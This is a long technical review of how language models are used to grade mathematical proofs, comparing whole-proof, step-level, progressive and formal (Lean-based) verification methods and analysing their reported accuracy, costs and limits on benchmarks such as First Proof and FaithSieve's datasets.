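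The published scores allow one to work back to the counts for two of the three groups of problems. Those for the IMO problems fit only if all 62 solutions were flawed, so that group can't show false rejections at all. The OpenMathReasoning group has 26 flawed solutions and 30 valid ones. Adding up the four graders gives:

| Grader's task | IMO: flawed rejected (of 248) | OpenMathReasoning: flawed rejected (of 104) | OpenMathReasoning: valid rejected (of 120) |
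|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole solution | 165 | 40 | 27 |
| Judge each step | 181 | 47 | 35 |
| Judge the whole, with error list | 187 | 65 | 35 |
| Judge each step, with error list | 205 | 73 | 37 |

The error list helped more than judging the steps separately. One solution in the dataset shows why. It looks for all n for which (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) is a perfect square, tries a few small values, and concludes that only n = 0 works. The answer is right, but the solution generalizes from a few cases without proof. A grader whose instructions list "using specific examples instead of general proof" as an error is likely to flag this. However, the list had an advantage because its entries come from the categories that the annotators used on these same solutions.

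With the error list in place, step judging still caught 26 more flawed solutions across the two groups and rejected only two more valid ones. It mainly helped lenient graders. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strictest of the four when judging whole solutions, step judging barely improved results with the list and made them slightly worse without the list.

Several differences between the studies help explain why the same rule was cheap here and expensive at NVIDIA:

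- **Length.** The solutions average five steps, and about three quarters have seven or fewer, so there are fewer chances for a false alarm.
- **Labels.** The annotators called a solution sound only if every step followed, which is exactly what the all-steps rule tests. In NVIDIA's data a proof with a small mistake can score six out of seven and count as valid, and a grader that correctly fails the mistaken step is then charged with a false rejection.
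- **Room for improvement.** Judging whole solutions, the four graders missed a third of the flawed IMO solutions and more than half of those from OpenMathReasoning. NVIDIA's whole-proof grader missed only 8%.

The size of the drop also depends on which class F1 treats as positive. NVIDIA's F1 fell from 76 to 52. Calculating F1 with "flawed" as the positive class, as Guo and colleagues do, gives a drop from about 93 to 91 on the same results.

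Guo and colleagues found that the advantage of step judging tended to grow as solutions got longer, which seems to contradict the arithmetic above. But very few of their solutions had more than nine steps, and in a set of mostly flawed solutions this F1 penalizes false rejections only lightly. This result therefore isn't good evidence that the all-steps rule is safe for long proofs.

### Checking a proof in larger parts

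A compromise is to check passages instead of steps. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, by a team at Tsinghua University, compares three procedures that all reject a proof as soon as any check reports an error. The simplest judges the whole proof several times. The "vertical" version divides the proof into chunks of a few lines and checks each one with the full proof in view. The "progressive" version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

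On 1,000 human-graded olympiad solutions, the progressive version raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, while the share of valid proofs it passed fell from 92% to 85%. Seven independent checks, each as error-prone as the first, would have passed only 54% of the valid proofs. The extra checks must therefore have wrongly rejected few valid proofs that the first check had passed.

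The prompt is probably part of the reason. The grader is instructed to pass a chunk that has only minor, easily fixed problems, so a small mistake doesn't make the whole proof fail, as it can when every step must pass. The procedure also stops dividing the proof before the chunks get very small.

The team also recorded what each method cost. Token counts here include the input, weighted by price.

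| Method | GPT-5-mini: balanced F1 | Tokens per proof | Qwen3-30B-A3B: balanced F1 | Tokens per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One whole-proof verdict | 0.78 | 3,000 | 0.52 | 3,100 |
| Twelve whole-proof verdicts | 0.87 | 35,700 | 0.77 | 40,700 |
| Whole, halves and quarters | 0.85 | 7,100 | 0.79 | 11,700 |

Twelve readings of the whole proof did about as well as seven checks of progressively smaller parts. So most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from checking several times and rejecting the proof if any check finds an error, while dividing the proof mainly reduces the compute needed. The NVIDIA experiment has no comparable control for repeated checking. Its step-by-step grader made many more calls than its whole-proof grader, and both used a majority vote instead of accepting any single objection.

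The Tsinghua team also used the checks to guide revisions of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's proofs for IMO 2025. By the team's own marking, direct attempts scored 13 of 42 points, revision with twelve whole-proof checks scored 17, and revision with the progressive method scored 22. The progressive method also used a quarter fewer tokens than the twelve checks. The test covered only six problems, and the scores on some of them didn't improve.

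The team then read samples of proofs that the progressive method had rejected although the dataset called them valid. This is how they classified the objections:

| Grader | Serious error that the annotators had missed | Minor issue | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The reviewers were judging their own method, so their findings call for some caution. But if they are roughly right, half the apparent false rejections by the GPT-5 models were correct, while nearly all of those by the small Qwen model were nonsense. The same count would be useful for the roughly 60 proofs labelled valid that NVIDIA's step-by-step grader rejected. Some may contain real errors that the experts missed, and others may have lost a point for a slip that the grader correctly flagged.

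## Writing out every step of research proofs

Nearly all the graders so far look for errors and pass a proof if they find none. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) explicitly requires the grader to be extremely skeptical, but to pass the proof if its best effort finds no specific flaw. A flawed proof therefore passes if the grader can't recognize its errors.

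*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) reverses this rule. The grader tries to write out each step in full, and a step it can't complete doesn't pass. Sun tested the procedure on 21 proofs from First Proof, a set of research-level questions. The grader accepted none of the 10 flawed proofs and rejected 3 of the 11 valid ones.

### A step passes only if the grader can complete it

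Sun justifies the reversal by arguing that plausible sentences make a flawed one among them look sound, an effect the paper calls "context poisoning". A grader that has to write out the missing reasoning can't rely on that impression. If the grader fails to find a valid expansion, the step is suspect, even if the grader can't identify the error.

An elaboration has to reach the same assertion as the original step, by the same route, in smaller moves. For each step i, the grader sorts what it uses into three sets:

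- Γᵢ, statements taken from the proof itself, such as earlier results and assumptions still in force
- Σᵢ, substantial statements from outside the proof, such as published theorems
- Tᵢ, routine background such as algebra and basic logic

The step is valid if all of these statements are sound and

Γᵢ ∪ Σᵢ ⊢ aᵢ, using Tᵢ,

where aᵢ is the step's assertion and ⊢ means that it follows by the standards of careful informal mathematics. Three steps from the opening example would come out like this:

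| Step | From the proof | From outside | Routine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof 1, step 2: the average of the ratios is at least 1 | The ratios are positive and their product is 1 | The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means | The cube root of 1 is 1 | Passes |
| Proof 2, step 3: S = T | The definitions of S and T | If swapping two variables turns S into T, then S = T | None | Fails, since the outside statement is false at (1, 2, 3) |
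| Proof 3, step 1: S is smallest when a = b = c | The numbers are positive | A "standard smoothing argument" | Unknown | Doesn't pass until the grader can write out the argument |

In Proof 2, S = T follows from the statement in the third column, but the grader catches the error because it has to write that statement down and find support for it. In Proof 3, the same requirement to find support counts against vague claims.

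### From splitting to a verdict

The grader is GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, running inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It is first prompted to split the proof into minimal deductions, and it keeps one file per step. Every sentence with mathematical content must appear word for word in at least one file, so the grader can't skip difficult ones.

Every step starts as OPEN. The grader picks the most critical open step and writes its elaboration. For each outside statement, it records the exact wording, a proof or a precise source, and why the statement applies. What Sun calls the theorem ledger lists the outside statements that still lack support. The step becomes VERIFIED only when the deduction is complete and every outside statement has support.

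To mark a step FLAWED, the grader must produce a flaw witness. Here the witness can also be an invalid inference or a contradiction with what the proof has already established. The grader's failure to prove a difficult claim is not a witness, so the step stays OPEN.

The grader then rechecks each alleged flaw under a separate prompt, rereading the sources and deciding whether the witness refutes the step or only exposes loose wording or an unstated convention. If the witness fails, the step goes back to OPEN and the grader still has to elaborate it. In DeepSeek's design, by contrast, deleting an invented fault could turn a rejection into a pass. The grader does not recheck steps marked VERIFIED, and Sun lists rechecking them as future work.

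When a step contains several deductions, the grader can split it further, and each new part starts as OPEN. The process ends in one of three ways:

- The grader accepts the proof when every step is VERIFIED.
- It rejects the proof when the second look confirms a flaw.
- It rejects the proof after five rounds in a row in which it neither verifies a step nor splits one.

The third ending reverses the requirement of first-error localization. The grader needs a written reason to pass a step, but it can reject a proof without finding an error, just because it got stuck.

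The prompts also forbid the grader from rescuing a step by substituting a different argument, or from accepting whatever paper a web search returns. No program enforces these rules or checks that the three sets are accurate. Sun expects that trying to write out the sets will be enough to expose errors.

### Where the 21 proofs came from

The questions come from *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own unpublished research, each with a known proof of about five pages or less, and released their solutions a week later. They said the set was not a benchmark, and they gave no grading scheme. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) confirms that the organisers did not grade the solutions people sent in.

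Sun therefore had to collect proofs and verdicts from several places:

| Who wrote the proofs | Valid | Flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent | 9 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 |
| Models that the organisers had tested themselves | 0 | 8 |

The organisers had tried their questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think and published comments on the best answers. Many of the faults they describe involve outside knowledge. In one answer, the model started from a false statement about how two measures from quantum field theory are related and then reasoned correctly. Other answers cited lemmas that don't exist. A grader that checks only whether each line follows from the one before would miss such faults. The theorem ledger is meant to catch them.

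Some of the labels are open to question, though Sun describes them as unambiguous. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) counted a proof as correct if it was publishable after minor revisions. Only five of seven experts rated proof 8B (question 8, Aletheia version B) correct. None of the seven reported an error, but most found parts of the proof vague or sketchy.

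Other verdicts had changed within days. Three experts passed 8A after a quick reading, but it was downgraded to "inadequate" after a closer look. The team first guessed that 7B was incorrect, then decided it was correct. Sun's set includes 7B and 8B as valid proofs but leaves out 8A, whose gaps would have made it a good test for a grader that has to complete every step.

Another weakness of the set is that Aletheia wrote nine of the eleven valid proofs but only one of the ten flawed ones. Passing every proof by Aletheia and failing the rest would grade 18 of the 21 correctly, as many as Sun's procedure did. Nobody has shown that a grader recognizes Aletheia's style, but results on this set can't rule it out.

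### Results

Sun compared the full procedure with three simpler graders based on the same model. The first is GPT-5.4 giving a verdict on the whole proof, with an ordinary prompt that Sun had tuned in preliminary tests. The second also gives a whole-proof verdict, but runs inside Codex with instructions to be strict and read sentence by sentence. The third splits the proof and judges each piece separately. Each grader read every proof three times, and the table shows averages. The last column follows from the error rates.

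| Grader | Flawed proofs passed (of 10) | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) | Correct (of 21) | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.33 | 2.67 | 16 | 0.76 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 2 | 3.67 | 15.33 | 0.73 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 1 | 2 | 18 | 0.86 |
| Full procedure | 0 | 3 | 18 | 0.84 |

On a flawed proof, Sun counted a grading as correct only if the grader also found the faulty step. The paper describes all failures on flawed proofs as acceptances, but some may have been rejections that identified the wrong step. The simpler graders' actual false acceptance rates could therefore be a little lower than reported.

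The full procedure accepted the fewest flawed proofs but only tied with the sentence-by-sentence grader overall. Their prompts are very similar. Both split the proof, keep a step OPEN unless the argument for it is convincing, require a witness to call a step FLAWED, and recheck alleged flaws. Only the full procedure uses the three sets and requires support for every outside statement. The comparison therefore tests Sun's record-keeping but not the reversed burden of proof, which both graders have.

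All three simpler graders repeatedly accepted proof 7A. The sentence-by-sentence grader accepted one flawed proof on average, so 7A probably accounts for the record's entire advantage. The disputed proof 8B, which the full procedure accepted in every run, could also break the tie. If Sun had labelled it flawed, the procedure would have one false acceptance and a total of 17. Any grader that rejected 8B would also gain a point if its objection matched the experts'.

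Neither step-level grader shows the sharp rise in false rejection that Mahdavi and colleagues found when every step had to pass. If a proof splits into 20 steps and false alarms are independent, a grader must wrongly reject fewer than 2% of sound steps to pass 8 of 11 valid proofs. Sun's grader probably manages this because its extra rounds let it return to an open step, look up a source and try again, whereas the NVIDIA grader's verdict on a step was final. However, repeated attempts also give a bad step more chances to pass.

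### Proof 7A and the doubling rule

The seventh question is whether a certain kind of infinite symmetry group Γ, containing an element of order two, can be the fundamental group of a closed manifold whose universal cover X is "rationally acyclic". This means that X, like a single point, has no holes detectable with rational coefficients. The answer is no, but Proof 7A reaches it with an invalid argument.

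It supposes that such a manifold exists. The element of order two then moves every point of X to a different point, and moves it back when applied again. Identifying each point with its partner gives a smaller space Y, and X covers Y twice. The proof relies on the *Euler characteristic*, written χ, which for a shape built from finitely many cells is the number of cells of even dimension minus the number of odd dimension. A double cover has two cells above each cell below, so

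χ(X) = 2χ(Y).

For example, the sphere has Euler characteristic χ = 2 and is a double cover of the projective plane, which has χ = 1. In 7A, χ(X) is 1 or −1, but the doubling rule makes it even. The proof uses this contradiction to conclude that no such manifold exists.

But X is infinite, so its cells can't be counted. For such spaces χ is defined using homology instead, and the doubling rule can fail. Shmuel Weinberger, who set the question, describes an infinite double cover in which both spaces have χ = 1, although the rule would require the cover to have χ = 2.

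The error is hard to spot because the rule is a textbook fact for finite shapes, and the proof states a version of it with technical conditions that sound sufficient. Google's systems had already checked the proof twice before Sun's test. Aletheia's built-in grader passed it, and then Gemini 3 Deep Think, acting as a journal reviewer, judged it "fixable" and rewrote it with the same error.

Sun's full procedure rejected 7A in all three runs. But the original text also contains a second argument that depends on the first, and the grader might have rejected 7A over an unrelated objection. So Sun removed the second argument, added an assumption whose absence had distracted the grader, and ran the procedure ten more times.

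The grader rejected the proof in nine of ten runs. In the other run, it marked the doubling step VERIFIED on the first pass without checking it carefully. A grader that accepts 7A one time in ten still has a 73% chance of rejecting it three times in a row, so the perfect score in the table overstates the procedure's reliability.

The grader's rejections also rested on a bad reason. When it marked the step FLAWED, it cited as its witness that the doubling claim contradicted what the proof had already established. The claim does, but 7A is a proof by contradiction, so it is supposed to reach a contradiction. The grader found the right sentence, but its reason would equally condemn a valid proof of this type, and Sun acknowledges that the reason was unsound. The procedure encourages this mistake by listing a contradiction with earlier steps as an acceptable witness.

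### Rejected for what the question left out

Two of the three valid proofs that the procedure rejected answer the tenth question. That question is how to efficiently solve a large system of equations involving a kernel matrix K, which records how similar each pair of data points is. The question describes K as positive semidefinite, meaning that xᵀKx ≥ 0 for every vector x. The grader objected that such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, so the proofs couldn't safely divide by the diagonal entries.

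By the definition, the grader is right. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) is positive semidefinite and has a zero on its diagonal. But people who work with these kernels take it for granted that the diagonal entries are positive, and Feng and colleagues' experts passed both proofs. The exception is also easy to handle. A positive semidefinite matrix satisfies

Kᵢⱼ² ≤ KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ,

so if Kᵢᵢ = 0, all of row i is zero and one can leave that data point out.

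A user who wants the theorem to hold exactly as stated would want to know about the zero, but the labels use a "minor revisions" standard, under which it shouldn't be grounds for rejecting the proof. The second look should have withdrawn the objection, since its instructions cover unstated conventions. Even then, the step would only have returned to OPEN, and the grader couldn't have completed it without adding the convention to its premises.

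Proof 7B, the third rejected proof, relied on a similar convention. Specialists usually assume that a semisimple group is *linear*, meaning that one can represent its elements faithfully as matrices. Some semisimple groups are not linear, and the question doesn't mention the restriction, so the grader lacked a premise that the proof needed.

When Sun supplied the linearity assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the procedure accepted 7B. In one successful run, the grader split a long step because it combined two deep facts about manifolds. Most of the steps still open depended on only two outside results. The grader marked one step FLAWED because its formula disagreed with a published theorem. The second look found that the theorem concerned a different object, so the step went back to OPEN. After the grader had supported both outside results, the remaining steps followed.

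This run doesn't show that linearity was the only obstacle, because Sun provided the reference sketch at the same time. The grader also did some of the proving itself. To support one of the outside results, it built its own four-part argument, going from real to complex coefficients and back. The rules allow it to prove an outside statement that the author only cited, but a strong grader could fill many gaps that way, and Huang and Yang's prompt forbids filling gaps.

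### How far the evidence goes

Ten flawed proofs are too few to establish a low false acceptance rate. A grader that passes one flawed proof in four would reject all ten about 6% of the time. Repeating each test three times shows how stable the verdicts are, but it doesn't test the grader on new kinds of error.

The full procedure also did much more work than the whole-proof graders, which gave a verdict after a single reading. It wrote a file for every step, searched the web, split steps and worked over many rounds. Sun notes the extra output but gives no token counts. Given the Tsinghua team's results with repeated whole-proof verdicts, several strict whole-proof readings by GPT-5.4 would have been a useful comparison.

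The proofs, the official solutions and the organisers' comments had also been public online for months, and the grader could search the web. Sun read the logs and repeated any run that mentioned First Proof. This check catches a grader that looks up the answer, but it can't detect what the model learned in training.

Sun's check with Gemini 3.1 Pro makes this concern more serious. Prompted simply to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, the model judged all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects that Google had tuned Gemini, directly or indirectly, on First Proof material, and that it therefore recognized solution routes it had seen before.

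Leakage may explain Gemini's score, but it could also have raised GPT-5.4's scores in the table. If leakage doesn't explain Gemini's score, then a one-line request to look for errors outperformed the whole procedure. Sun doesn't report how Gemini did when asked simply whether the proof is correct. That result might have helped decide between the two explanations, because leaked answers should help with either wording. Testing GPT-5.4 with the same one-line request would also be useful.

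The ICML 2026 workshop version of the paper, *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*, is a little more cautious. The earlier abstract stated that the comparison with simpler graders "demonstrates" that the constraints are indispensable, and that unconstrained whole-proof prompts consistently fail to locate subtle errors. The workshop abstract states only that the comparison "suggests" that elaboration and control over outside sources are indispensable, and it omits the claim about whole-proof prompts. Even the weaker wording is hard to reconcile with the tie at 18.

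Nobody appears to have independently replicated Sun's procedure yet. The closest test is by Barkallah and colleagues, who used proofs from First Proof's second batch. The organisers arranged grading for this batch, unlike the first, and two or three mathematicians refereed each proof by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems. Barkallah and colleagues left out one system whose proofs contained many errors and kept only proofs on which the referees clearly agreed, which left 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones.

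Their module-by-module grader looks for errors, so the burden of proof is the usual one. But some of its instructions resemble Sun's. It must confirm that the objects in the proof are well defined, check every use of a cited result, and try to find counterexamples. The ordinary grader they compared it with received the same instructions.

Three correct proofs are too few to measure false rejection. But the set links each of its 24 known errors to an exact passage in the proof, which Sun's evaluation does not do. Running Sun's procedure on these proofs would show how often it stops at the passage the referees objected to and how often it gets stuck somewhere else.

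## FaithSieve and the size of a step

Most of the graders described so far use the steps of a proof as given, whether they come from the model that wrote the proof or from paragraph breaks. Sun's grader splits a step further when it gets stuck. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a grader around splitting steps, because one step in an annotator's numbering can contain several inferences that need separate checks. When they tested splitting separately from the rest of the system, it helped a small model a great deal and a strong one hardly at all.

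### The labelled step and the inference

Suppose the end of Proof 2 from the opening section came as a single step: "By symmetry S = T, so S + T ≥ 6 gives S ≥ 3." A grader that only checks whether S ≥ 3 follows from S + T ≥ 6 will conclude that it does, since S ≥ 3 is true and Proof 1 shows how to derive it. But the step relies on S = T, which is false at (1, 2, 3), so the written argument fails even though its conclusion can be proved another way.

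Wang and colleagues raise this issue because their system uses Lean, and a strong automatic prover can derive c from a without using the bad claim b. A language model that can solve the problem could skip b in the same way. They therefore distinguish the *labelled step*, which the annotators number and the grader reports in the end, from the *small inference* (an "EdgeUnit" in the paper), which the grader checks.

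### Changes of assumptions and goal

A model first breaks each labelled step into substeps, ideally with one inference each. Its instructions are to leave errors in place and to keep words such as "only" and "unique", since a claim can depend on them. The model then describes the proof as a tree of states. A state consists of the assumptions Γ available at that point and the current goal G, and a small inference moves the proof from one state to another:

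(Γ, G) → (Γ′, G′).

If the inference adds a fact h, then Γ′ = Γ ∪ {h}, and the grader must check that h follows from Γ. If the inference changes the goal, the grader must check that proving G′ is enough to prove G. If it does both, the grader must check h separately before the proof may rely on it.

A case split creates several new states at once. In one of the paper's examples, the proof splits on whether m is odd or even. The odd branch gains the assumption "m is odd" and has the goal (n, m) = (1, 1). The even branch gains "m is even" and has the goal (n, m) = (3, 2). The equation 2ⁿ + 1 = 3ᵐ in positive integers has exactly these two solutions, so it can serve as an illustration. An author could put the whole argument into one labelled step:

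> If m is odd, 3ᵐ leaves remainder 3 on division by 8, so n = 1 and m = 1. If m is even, write m = 2k. Then 2ⁿ = (3ᵏ − 1)(3ᵏ + 1), so n = 3 and m = 2.

This step contains at least five inferences:

| Small inference | Assumption it uses | What the grader has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Split on the parity of m | m is a positive integer | Odd and even together cover every m |
| 3ᵐ leaves remainder 3 | m is odd | Odd powers of 3 all leave remainder 3 |
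| n = 1 and m = 1 | 2ⁿ leaves remainder 2 | No other power of 2 does |
| 2ⁿ = (3ᵏ − 1)(3ᵏ + 1) | m = 2k | The product equals 3ᵐ − 1 |
| n = 3 and m = 2 | The factorization | The factors are powers of 2 that differ by 2, so they are 2 and 4 |

If the author had written n = 4 at the end, only the last inference would fail, but an annotator would mark the whole step as wrong. The system links every substep to the labelled step it came from so that it can report errors in the annotators' numbering. It reports the earliest labelled step that contains an inference with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, the system gives all the collected evidence to a model, which outputs either "correct" or a risky step. Since the score depends only on the labelled step, a grader that picks the right step gets full credit even if it misidentifies which inference in that step fails.

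The splitting can also damage the proof. When two experts reviewed 50 split proofs, they concluded that the first error had survived in 43.

### From sixteen inferences to one verdict

FaithSieve splits the olympiad proofs in its study into about 16 small inferences each, on average. Checking every inference formally would take a lot of computation, so a model first scores how suspicious each one looks. The closer review then covers only the earliest suspicious inference and up to six before it. In a test on 50 proofs, 25 of them flawed, the reviewed inferences included the first error in 23 of the flawed proofs.

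It also flagged 57 of the 482 inferences that a human reviewer considered sound, or about 12%. If every inference had to pass, false alarms at that rate could cause most valid proofs to be rejected, but in FaithSieve a flag only leads to further checks.

The model writes Lean statements for many of the flagged inferences and tries to prove or refute them. A failed attempt counts as no evidence either way. Before accepting a result, the system checks whether the Lean statement means the same as the original claim, but this check accepted 13 of the 20 statements that human experts judged unfaithful.

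### What splitting did for two models

The olympiad set has proofs for 350 problems in algebra and number theory, and 197 of the proofs are flawed. The university set has proofs for 200 problems from textbooks in six areas, including topology and real analysis, and 70 of the proofs are flawed. GPT-4o, an old and weak model by 2026 standards, wrote all the proofs. Doctoral students in mathematics marked the first step that breaks each flawed proof and ignored slips that a reader could repair.

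In the paper's baseline, called direct judging, a model reads the problem and the numbered proof and must answer either "correct" or the number of the first wrong step. Because the baseline already localizes the first error, the study compares ways of localizing errors. It can't show whether localization makes a grader stricter than asking only for a verdict would.

The table gives results on the olympiad set. Binary accuracy, unlike exact accuracy, requires only the right verdict.

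| Version | GPT-5.4: exact / binary | Qwen3.5-9B: exact / binary |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 72.29 / 88.29 | 53.71 / 76.00 |
| One reading of the tree of states | 75.71 / 88.57 | 65.71 / 77.71 |
| Small inferences reviewed in plain language | 73.43 / 88.00 | 71.14 / 86.00 |
| Full system without small inferences | 60.86 / 72.29 | 62.29 / 77.71 |
| Full system without a strict check of meaning | 70.86 / 86.29 | 70.86 / 86.00 |
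| Full system | 81.43 / 93.71 | 74.00 / 89.14 |

Reviewing small inferences in plain language raised the number of proofs Qwen got exactly right from 188 to 249. GPT-5.4 rose from 253 to 257 but got one more verdict wrong. Qwen, with nine billion parameters, thus came within about two points of GPT-5.4 when both used this review. Qwen probably gained more because, unlike GPT-5.4, it can't break a long step into smaller ones as it reads.

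The formal checks had the opposite pattern, adding eight points of exact accuracy for GPT-5.4 and about three for Qwen. Each model has to write its own Lean statements and proofs, which may be why the stronger one gained more.

Wang and colleagues see the best evidence for small inferences in the fourth row, where removing them lowered GPT-5.4's score by more than 20 points. But this version did much worse than direct judging, which has no small inferences either. It still collected formal evidence, but about whole labelled steps, where a proof that a implies c can hide a false intermediate claim b. The drop shows that formal evidence about large steps is misleading, not that GPT-5.4 reads a proof better in small pieces. The test also reused stored output from the full system and changed one part, so the later stages may have received unsuitable input.

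For GPT-5.4, one reading of the whole tree did slightly better than separate reviews of its parts. Barkallah and colleagues found something similar with GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify. When they judged each original step in a separate call with the full solution in view, they needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to catch as many wrong steps as one ordinary reading did. A single reading of the proof rewritten as self-contained modules beat a single reading of the original, even though the modules were about as large as the original steps, with averages of 9.9 modules and 9.3 steps per solution. Stating the premises and conclusion of each part seems to matter more here than making the parts smaller.

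### Why Hard2Verify points the other way

On Hard2Verify, labelling every step instead of naming the first error raised balanced F1 for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but lowered it for several weaker models. In FaithSieve, the weaker model gained the most, though the two experiments differ in at least four ways.

Pandit and colleagues changed the answer format but left the steps as the author model had written them. A weak grader had to label every step, long or short, in one response, which is harder than naming a single step. FaithSieve makes the task easier by having the grader review one small claim at a time, with its assumptions and goal written out. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, weaker models also tended to gain more from checks on smaller parts, but they rejected more valid proofs.

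The graders also had different amounts of room to reason. Both Hard2Verify prompts asked for written reasoning, and the reasoning models ran at their highest setting. FaithSieve's direct judge had to reply with only a label, and on the university set its output was limited to 64 tokens. Some of Qwen's gain may therefore come from being able to write out any reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was close to the top on VerifierBench, but as a direct judge of the olympiad proofs it scored only 48.0% exact, below the much smaller Qwen, so the baseline seems to be a poor measure of what these models can do.

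The choice of score also exaggerates the conflict. Balanced F1 combines two rates, and by their plain average, 19 of the 23 graders on Hard2Verify improved when they labelled every step. One was the small Qwen3-8B, whose average rose from 46% to 57% while its balanced F1 fell from 34 to 29. Exact accuracy behaves much like the plain average on FaithSieve's olympiad set, where 44% of the proofs are valid. FaithSieve doesn't report how much of Qwen's gain came from passing valid proofs and how much from locating errors, so Qwen may also have become more lenient there.

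Finally, GPT-4o's proofs are easier to grade than those by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a direct judge, GPT-5.4 passed only 8 of the 197 flawed olympiad proofs, so splitting could hardly improve those verdicts. It found the right step in only 133, which left more room to improve, but plain-language review raised its exact total by just four proofs. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-5.4 would gain more on proofs by stronger models.

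### Fewer false rejections

The appendix gives enough detail to separate GPT-5.4's mistakes:

| Set and grader | Flawed, passed | Flawed, rejected at another step | Flawed, right step named | Valid, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad, direct | 8 | 56 | 133 | 33 of 153 |
| Olympiad, full system | 8 | 43 | 146 | 14 of 153 |
| University, direct | 4 | 24 | 42 | 22 of 130 |
| University, full system | 6 | 16 | 48 | 9 of 130 |

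The verdicts improved because false rejection fell from 22% to 9% on the olympiad proofs and from 17% to 7% on the university proofs. False acceptance stayed at about 4% on the olympiad proofs and rose from 6% to 9% on the university proofs, a difference of two proofs. The full system was also better at naming the right step, which accounts for 13 of the 32 additional olympiad proofs it got exactly right.

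The design helps explain this. The direct judge's prompt counts any unjustified claim as an error, a stricter rule than the annotators followed, so it probably produces many objections that a closer look can dismiss. Only inferences that the search has flagged can go on to a formal check, so Lean cannot find the real error if the search misses it. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has a similar limit.

### Token costs and equal budgets

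In a cost test on 50 problems, GPT-5.4 used about 125,000 tokens per problem with FaithSieve and 911 with direct judging, a ratio of 137 to 1. For Qwen the ratio was 152 to 1. Wang and colleagues therefore tried spending a similar budget on methods without Lean. They ran these controls with Qwen on 200 items from BIG-Bench Mistake, half of them flawed:

| Method | Exact | Binary | Tokens, relative to FaithSieve |
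|---|---|---|---|
| FaithSieve | 61.0 | 74.5 | 100% |
| One direct answer | 51.6 | 55.7 | 0.4% |
| Most common of 241 direct answers | 51.0 | 53.0 | 100% |
| Panel of separate reviewers | 52.0 | 56.0 | 124% |
| Plain-language splitting, with a challenger and a defender | 55.5 | 57.0 | 83% |

Asking Qwen repeatedly did not help, partly because it gave the same answer all 241 times on 90 of the 200 items. Acting on any single objection might have caught more flaws, as it did on Hard2Verify. Splitting in plain language helped by about four points, far less than it did on the olympiad proofs.

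However, these items involve arithmetic, tracking shuffled objects and matching brackets rather than proofs. Their steps are often already single small inferences, so splitting them helps less. Arithmetic also suits formal checking unusually well. On the university proofs, GPT-5.4 reached 76.0% exact accuracy both with five direct answers and with two critics and an adjudicator, against 84.5% for FaithSieve, but the five direct answers used only a few thousand tokens. The paper has no equal-budget comparison on either set of proofs, and none in which GPT-5.4 uses 125,000 tokens to reason about one proof before it names a step.

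## Arguments that leave no single step to blame

Splitting a proof into smaller pieces exposes an error only if one of the pieces is wrong, and in some bad arguments none is. The author may leave out a case, appeal to a "standard argument" without giving it, or pack a page of reasoning into one sentence. A long proof can also be doubtful as a whole even though each step looks fine. A grader that has to identify a faulty step may be unable to do so in these cases, even when it has good reason to reject the proof.

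### Four ways to hide a gap

An *omitted case* leaves no trace in the text. Here is another attempt at the opening inequality, S = a/b + b/c + c/a ≥ 3, again with T = b/a + c/b + a/c:

> **Proof 4.** (1) As in Proof 2, S + T ≥ 6. (2) Rotating the letters changes neither S nor T, so let a be the largest. (3) If c ≥ b, then S − T = (a − b)(b − c)(c − a)/(abc) ≥ 0, so 2S ≥ S + T ≥ 6. (4) So S ≥ 3.

Every statement here is true, but the proof never deals with the case b > c. Its method fails in that case because S is then at most T. For instance, at (3, 2, 1), S is 23/6 and T is 25/6.

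A *vague claim* is too imprecise to be false. An *overlong step* makes a definite claim but contains several inferences, and a grader may compare only its beginning with its end. If a proof is written as a single step, naming the first bad step is the same as judging the whole proof.

With *spread doubt*, the grader finds each step likely but not certain. Twenty steps held at 97% give

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

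for the whole proof if the errors are independent. Without independence, the figure can lie anywhere from 40%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 97%, if they always do.

When a grader's doubt is spread across many steps, its answer can depend on the output format. Suppose it assigns each step an independent 97% chance of being correct and gives whichever answer is most likely to be right. If it must give a verdict on the whole proof, it should reject any proof of 23 steps or more, since 0.97²³ is just under one half. If it must instead identify the first error or answer "no error", it should answer "no error" for proofs of up to 115 steps, because the chance that the whole proof is correct stays above 3%, while no single step has more than a 3% chance of being the first error. In this second format, it would pass a 50-step proof that it rates 78% likely to be flawed.

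Proof 3, the vague proof from the opening example, claims that "a standard smoothing argument" shows S to be smallest when a = b = c. Each kind of gap suggests a test for it:

| Possible gap | Test | Result for Proof 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted case | Does the argument cover everything in the theorem? | Yes, step 1 is about all positive a, b and c |
| Vague claim | Does the argument work on every reasonable reading? | No, smoothing the ratios works but smoothing the variables doesn't |
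| Overlong step | Does any step stand for several inferences? | Yes, step 1 stands for the whole proof |
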